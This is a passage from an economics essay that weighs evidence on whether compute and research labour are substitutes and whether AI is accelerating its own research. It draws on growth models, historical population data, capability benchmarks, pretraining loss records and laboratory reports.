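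"Research capital" here also covers more than instruments and computers. The US national accounts count research spending, including researchers' salaries, as investment, so a stock built from that series partly measures accumulated past research. Growiec and colleagues also calculate the cost of using this capital from interest rates and a fixed depreciation rate, which leaves out the steep fall in the price of computing. Their estimate of σ is reasonable evidence that people and accumulated research assets are complements, but weak evidence about AI researchers and chips.

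### Compute and skill in computer vision

A researcher can also estimate σ without prices, by comparing teams with different mixes of inputs. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, did this with 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They measured each paper's progress by how much its model improved on earlier ones, and its equipment by the compute used to train the model. To measure the team's skill, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal from its authors' records.

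With both tasks pooled, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% more progress, and 1% more skill with 0.28–0.30% more. These figures imply that a cost-minimizing team would spend a little over a third of its budget on compute. Across all the models, that share ranges from 29% to 44%, while equipment accounts for less than 20% of spending in most American science and engineering.

Besiroglu and colleagues tested σ by looking at teams with unbalanced inputs. Under Cobb-Douglas, only the separate effects of compute and skill matter. If the inputs are complements, a team with plenty of one and little of the other does worse than those effects predict. For example, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a team with ten times as much compute as skill would make 23% less progress than under Cobb-Douglas. They found no clear penalty or bonus for imbalance, and their estimates of σ cluster tightly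 around 1.

This test avoids the problem of falling prices, because it compares papers from the same period. But it measures only the compute used to train the published model, and leaves out the experiments that came before. A larger training run also improves a model's score directly, even if the team has discovered nothing. The result may therefore show how compute and skill combine to build a good model, rather than how they combine to find better algorithms.

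Besiroglu and colleagues also calculate that if all American research became as dependent on capital as computer vision, long-run productivity growth would rise to 2.1–2.4% a year, from an average of 1.2% since 1948. The calculation relies on a σ of 1 and on a β of only 0.5, far below the US estimate of 3.1.

### Laboratories that lost their equipment

Accidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's spending decisions. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2021) follows scientists whose institutions suffered explosions, fires and floods. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost specialized equipment and materials, built up over years for a particular line of research, published substantially less for a long time. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2021) adds that scientists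 in older laboratories, who had probably lost more obsolete equipment, were more likely to change direction and regain their productivity.

These scientists kept their knowledge and ability, so thinking did not fully replace what they lost. But a lasting loss of output is consistent with almost any σ. The table shows how much research effort declines under four functions when both inputs start equal and have equal weights.

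| Equipment lost | Addition | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 29% | 33% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

The first three functions give nearly the same results when half the equipment is lost, so estimating σ requires comparing small losses with nearly total ones. Much past thinking also goes into specialized equipment, such as the years spent breeding a strain of mice, so losing it isn't purely a loss of K. An AI company's chips are closer to the generic equipment that scientists replaced quickly, but only if the company can buy more.

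*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared losses of both inputs in Germany, where the Nazi government dismissed many scientists and Allied bombing later destroyed research facilities. A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. A 10% loss of facilities reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. The fourfold difference suggests that thinking had about 80% of the weight in research at the time. Losses this small are enough to estimate the weights but provide almost no information about σ, and most of the equipment in modern laboratories didn't exist in the 1940s.

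### What AI labour has changed so far

AI tools have increased one kind of thinking very quickly while other inputs have grown more slowly. Suppose a company's programmers use AI to write three times as much code as before, but the company releases only 30% more software.

Different values of σ fit the gap equally well, even though it looks like a bottleneck. Cobb-Douglas fits if coding has a weight of 24%, a σ of 0.5 fits if the weight is 35%, and simple addition fits if it is 15%. Choosing between them would require knowing coding's share of the cost of a release before AI arrived. The slower inputs to software also include human work such as design and review, so a gap like this is better evidence about bottlenecks between kinds of thinking than about equipment.

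Reports from AI companies suggest a gap of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise between 2024 and mid-2026 in the code that Anthropic engineers merged per day. Self-reported productivity gains are smaller, at roughly fourfold in Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos Preview model and 1.4-fold to twofold in a METR survey of technical workers. None of these figures measures how much faster the research advanced.

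AI systems are also much better at some research tasks than at others. In AI companies' own tests, as Cunningham and colleagues summarize them, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but have low success rates in complex debugging. Suppose a project needs one task of each kind, and agents succeed 80% of the time at the optimization and 25% of the time at the debugging. If the outcomes are independent, agents finish the project unaided 20% of the time. Success rates help estimate the automated share f, but they don't measure how much progress a laboratory would make with more agents and the same number of chips.

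Spending on agents has also grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Agents became cheaper, but they also became able to do work they couldn't do before, which would raise spending on them at any σ. The rise would suggest that agents are substitutes for other inputs if lower prices alone had caused it.

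In the NanoGPT speedrun contest, four records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, though one agent found a setting that the software had silently ignored for months. The teams didn't disclose how much compute they used or how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate what mix of thinking and equipment produced the records. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon" to compare the costs of agents and people. The technology news site The Decoder calls the metric's early results on the speedrun underwhelming. The metric shows whether AI labour can replace human labour, not whether either can replace chips.

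Tests of automated research systems come closer to measuring the trade-off between thinking and experiments. *PrimeScientist* (2026) compares two systems that each had a million tokens, or units of text, for each of six tasks. The PrimeScientist system used more of its tokens for planning and made 112 research attempts, while AutoResearch made 158. PrimeScientist's results were comparable or better, so extra planning replaced about 29% of the attempts. This is direct evidence that planning can replace some attempts, but it covers only one modest change in the mix and doesn't show whether planning could replace 99% of them.

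*TasteVal* (2026) measures the experimental taste of AI systems and human experts as a multiplier on compute. On the usual reading, a researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets as much from a given amount of compute as an ordinary researcher gets from twice that amount. If the multiplier were the same at every budget, better taste would raise the ceiling that a fixed stock of chips sets. *TasteVal* also reports how scores improve when a system repeats a task and keeps its best attempt. Each repeat adds both thinking and chip time, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

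### Randomizing compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the trade-off directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and recording how much each improves the software. Random assignment would remove the main problem with company data, which is that compute, staff, prices and methods all changed together.

Varying compute alone would show how much compute matters now, but σ also depends on how the value of compute changes with the amount of thinking. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest randomizing both inputs, using AI labour because human teams are expensive. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

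The three answers would determine whether σ is above or below 1. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), the gain from more researchers multiplied by the gain from more compute equals the gain from both together. If the product is smaller than the joint gain, the inputs are complements (σ < 1), and if it is larger, they are substitutes (σ > 1). This holds for any weights and any crowding exponent λ. The table shows the product for equal weights and λ = 1.

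| Function | Product when each input doubles | Product when each input rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.25 | 30 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2 | 10 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 1.95 | 7.7 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 1.91 | 6.0 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 1.78 | 3.3 |
| Gain from raising both inputs | 2 | 10 |

With doublings, a ρ of −0.4 changes the product by less than 5%, and no manager's guess is that accurate. With tenfold changes, the difference is 40%, which an experiment with enough teams could detect. The range of budgets therefore matters at least as much as the number of participants.

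No AI company appears to have published such an experiment, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they wanted from companies. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment for a version with AI agents. An agent receives a fixed budget and decides how much to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Every operation costs money, and work stops when the budget runs out. An experimenter can vary the total budget to measure the returns to all resources together. Estimating σ would also require separate limits on the agent's thinking and on its compute for training.

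Even a well-run experiment might underestimate how far thinking can replace compute, because a team that suddenly loses most of its chips has had no time to invent methods that need fewer. It would also be hard to include frontier-scale experiments, which are central to the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's own results. As Ho and Whitfill point out, testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

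## Checking a model against the record of growth

Once a modeller has chosen the forms and estimated the exponents, comparing the model's growth path with history is often a weak test. Suppose income per person is growing by 2% a year on a hyperbolic path that reaches infinity in 100 years. The growth rate on such a path is inversely proportional to the time left, so after ten years it is 2.22%, only 11% higher. Booms and recessions can easily move yearly growth by two percentage points, which gives a ten-year average a standard error of about 0.6 points, roughly three times the 0.22-point increase.

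With that much noise, comparing the first half of the record with the second would reveal the acceleration at two standard errors only after about 55 years of data. By then growth would be 4.4% and infinity only 45 years away. The three endings that Jones and Tonetti simulated stay indistinguishable for even longer. A useful test therefore needs either a much longer record or a quantity that changes much faster than national income.

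### A million years of population

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses the longest available record of growth. Its model assumes that more people produce more technology, because everyone can use the same idea. It also assumes, as Malthus argued, that the level of technology limits population, so a better plough eventually leads to more people rather than richer ones.

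With λ = 1 and β = 0, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population N. If a 1% improvement in technology supports η% more people, population grows η times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to N and it follows a hyperbola over time.

The growth rates below are calculated from Kremer's population figures, as listed in DeLong (1998). The last column shows each rate divided by the typical population of the period. This ratio would be constant if Kremer's prediction held exactly.

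| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.00035% | 0.50% |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.028% | 1.98% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 1.33% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.044% | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.094% | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% | 0.55% |
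| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% | 0.55% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% | 0.31% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.75% | 0.45% |

The growth rate rises 5,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the final column varies by a factor of about ten. Proportionality therefore fits the broad pattern fairly well but particular periods poorly. For example, growth slowed sharply in the first millennium AD, although there were more people than ever before.

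Kremer's second test compares societies that had no contact with one another and so couldn't share technology. Those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This test relies less on exact population figures. But there were few such societies, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have helped them regardless of their population.

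Neither test requires β to be zero. With a positive β, technology grows at a rate proportional to N^(λ−β/η), which rises with population if β is below λ · η. If land accounts for a third of farm output, η is 3, so with λ = 1 growth accelerates for any β below 3. This is why Kremer's evidence fits Jones's form as well as Romer's. The US estimate of 3.1 is just over that limit, so the model would need a somewhat lower β or a smaller share for land to reproduce the ancient acceleration.

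### Forecasting from the whole record

A plague that kills a third of the population lowers the starting point for later growth, but fitting a curve to this record treats every departure from the curve as an error that leaves the future unchanged. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) therefore models gross world product since 10,000 BC or earlier as a stochastic diffusion, in which random shocks push the economy off its path and growth continues from the new level. The model produces a probability distribution for future output instead of a single curve.

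The fitted model implies that output will almost certainly become infinite, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman calls this implausible but doesn't think it invalidates the approach. If the model also lets the economy affect its stock of natural resources, the infinities disappear, and explosive growth can turn into collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term, and that the range of credible futures is wide.

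The last century fits a hyperbola badly. If population growth had stayed at 0.55% a year for each billion people, as it was from 1750 to 1900, world population would have become infinite in about 2001, when it was actually about six billion. Income growth in the richest countries didn't accelerate either. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. If its growth had followed a hyperbola from 2% a year in 1900 to infinity in 2047, it would have reached 14% a year by 2026.

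The hyperbola failed because Malthus's assumption stopped holding. As people got richer, they had smaller families, so extra output no longer led to extra researchers. That left Jones's explanation of steady growth, in which a growing research effort offsets the rising difficulty of research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count this as evidence for the semi-endogenous model, since one equation accounts for both the ancient acceleration and its later absence. They credit the model with a third success, its prediction that long-run growth should be close to the fastest rates of population growth, or about 3% a year. No economy has grown much faster than that for very long. This is moderate support at best, because economists already knew these facts when they developed the theory. Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to accounts that treat institutions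 as the deeper cause of growth.

If they are right, automation could restart the old acceleration, because output could again be turned into researchers. They calculate that with r = 0.32, growth is hyperbolic if doubling all machines, including AI workers, raises output by more than about 60% (an exponent of 0.68) with technology held fixed. They give about even odds this century to widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year.

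### How good the ancient figures are

World population figures for 10,000 BC are estimates, and the published series have few independent sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces where the figures come from. The economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones for all his population estimates for years before 1500. DeLong took population figures from Kremer.

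The output figures are weaker still. One of DeLong's two methods estimates output before 1820 by assuming a constant relationship between population growth and income per person. Any acceleration in the population series then appears in the output series by construction, so finding a hyperbola in both is not much stronger evidence than finding it in one. DeLong's other method, which makes simple assumptions about income in each region, yields similar totals, but DeLong warns that agreement between the estimates doesn't make them correct.

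Errors in population estimates matter much more for some conclusions than for others. Raising the estimate for 10,000 BC from 4 million people to 10 million lowers the estimated growth rate over the next nine thousand years from 0.028% to 0.018% a year, which is still tiny by modern standards. But raising the estimate for the year 1 from 170 million to 250 million lowers the rate over the next thousand years from 0.044% to 0.006%. The data can therefore show that growth is far faster now than in antiquity, but not that it sped up smoothly in between.

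A series of exponential phases fits the record about as well as a smooth hyperbola. Growth might have been steady and very slow among foragers, faster among farmers and faster again in industrial economies. The two accounts imply different futures. A long period of steady 2% growth is hard to explain if growth is hyperbolic, but it is normal if growth comes in phases, in which case a new phase could begin with little warning.

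### Four measures of AI capability

AI changes fast enough for a few years of data to be informative. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score.
- METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm.
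- A mathematics index combines several mathematics benchmarks.
- WeirdML V2 tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curve to the early part of a record, measured the error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

The first three measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the form of growth. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

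A trend made of two straight lines suggests that a new method raised the pace once, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising it. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A hyperbola with a slope of 6 points a year in mid-2023 and 14 in mid-2025 would have a slope of 26 by mid-2026 and reach infinity in 2029. METR has found no break in the ECI trend in early 2026, which is evidence against a hyperbola this steep, but not against one that reaches infinity later.

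Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the scale of each measure. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means that the time horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve on that scale means that it grows double-exponentially. ECI points have no natural unit. The measures also may not be independent. Programming and mathematics dominate all three measures that accelerated, and AI developers train heavily on those subjects, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to reveal a modest break in the trend.

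### OpenAI's pretraining record

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later train it on tasks by trial and error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding AI's advance. He proposes a different kind of record, which tracks that progress by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss.

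*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next in a text. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability the models assigned to the right continuation rose by 2% a year before the change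 and by 17% a year after it. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that the ratio between the two rates of decline in loss could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The timing does not match the capability measures. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from the second stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of that stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

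Progress on the capability measures therefore sped up in 2024, when loss was nearly flat, and loss improved faster in 2026, when the public capability measures stayed on trend. A growth model with a single technology level A can't reproduce both breaks. METR suggests that a second quantity, how well an AI model uses a long written answer, drives much of the benchmark progress. If so, a growth model needs at least two stocks of knowledge for AI software, each with its own research equation.

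The break in loss is also less certain than a ratio of seven makes it look. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in December, also seems to speed up in 2026, but less clearly. Mowshowitz mentions Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and its models have not all split text into tokens in the same way.

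### What rising compute could explain

Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of time. Without that plot, the record can't show how much of the faster progress came from better research. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the length of task its models could complete both grew roughly exponentially, so growth in either could have driven growth in the other.

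Scaling laws, which describe how loss depends on compute, help to narrow the possibilities. They usually have the form

loss = floor + a · C^(−b)

where C is effective compute, and the floor, *a* and *b* are constants. The yearly fall in loss is then b times the distance from the floor times the growth rate of C. That distance shrinks as models improve, so constant growth in compute should make the fall slow down. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the growth rate of C has to rise at least sevenfold. If C had been growing by 50% a year, it would have to start growing 17-fold a year. If it had been tripling every year, it would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, which isn't credible. OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining must therefore have grown slowly before 2026, or the scaling law itself must have changed.

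gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours slow growth before 2026. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research together with compute it hadn't been able to use. No help from AI is needed to explain the break, and any form of the research equation can produce it. The explanation makes a prediction that a feedback loop doesn't, which is that progress will slow again once the stored-up gains run out. Less than a year of data after the break can't settle that.

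Growing compute can also inflate the estimated returns to research, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes correcting for this by comparing the new algorithms with the old ones at the old scale. In an invented example, the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient at this year's scale but 2.5 times as efficient at last year's. Davidson considers the bias small because companies probably measure progress every few months. But in the example the correction lowers the estimated returns, r, by about a quarter, which matters when estimates of r for AI software are close to 1.

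In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of each year's public methods and each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, to measure how much of the progress came from better data. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The split may differ for frontier models, which are far larger than those in the experiment.

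### Two laboratories, two answers

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which drew on internal records and interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate: capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's work on AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

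In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers another interpretation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, a company that had already gone through the first should now be improving four times as fast as it originally was. Instead, each company sped up only once, as one would expect if both adopted the same training method at different times. This is a good reason to doubt that the public data show a feedback loop, though METR also saw internal data that could.

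According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

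The two statements are compatible if AI's help replaced some other source of progress that was weakening. In the research equation, a positive β produces a steady growth rate with ever more effort, but so does a bottleneck if code was never the scarce input. Google DeepMind's steady index is therefore evidence against a strong feedback loop there so far, but it doesn't show what is holding the loop back.

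Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much research AI can already do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate of the frontier time horizon at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. That estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap partly reflects differences in the tasks counted, since staff may give AI unusually messy tasks and success rates at OpenAI vary widely by type of task. But if AI completes far less real research than benchmarks suggest, the automated share f is still low, and slow progress today is weak evidence of what will happen when f is high.

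### Mathematics and laboratory science

Models with bottlenecks predict that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics, which is nearly all thinking, much more than laboratory science. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate hard tasks, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a proof-checking language, certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

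Proteins take longer to check. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, also from November, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins to bind to chosen targets. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. At that rate, a laboratory that can test 100 designs a week will find about 11 that work each week, whether the model proposes a thousand or a million. A better model can raise that rate, but even a perfect one could make the tests only about nine times as productive. A protein that binds its target in a dish still needs years of testing before it can become a medicine.

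The contrast is consistent with a bottleneck but doesn't establish that one exists. The table assumes that thinking makes up 99% of the input in mathematics and 50% in a laboratory science, and shows how much research effort rises in each when thinking increases a thousandfold and equipment stays the same.

| Function | Mathematics | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 933 times | 32 times |
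| CES, ρ = −1 | 91 times | 2.0 times |

Mathematics gains 30 times as much as laboratory science under Cobb-Douglas, which has no bottleneck, and 46 times as much under the CES function, so a difference between fields is mostly evidence that they use different amounts of thinking. Testing for a ceiling would require following a single laboratory science as thinking keeps growing. Another thousandfold increase in thinking would multiply its research effort by 32 again under Cobb-Douglas but would barely raise it under the CES function.

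A second advantage of mathematics is that a computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of problems and reward it for correct answers. AI does much worse at work that needs no laboratory but that a computer can't check. In METR tests described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If equipment were the only obstacle, AI should have advanced as quickly on such work as in mathematics.

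The evidence therefore supports dividing research into tasks more than it supports any particular value of σ. Slow, expensive checking appears to limit AI in both protein design and philosophy, but for different reasons. Proteins must be tested physically, which takes equipment and time however good the designer is, while checking a philosophical argument requires only better judgment, which future AI systems might supply.
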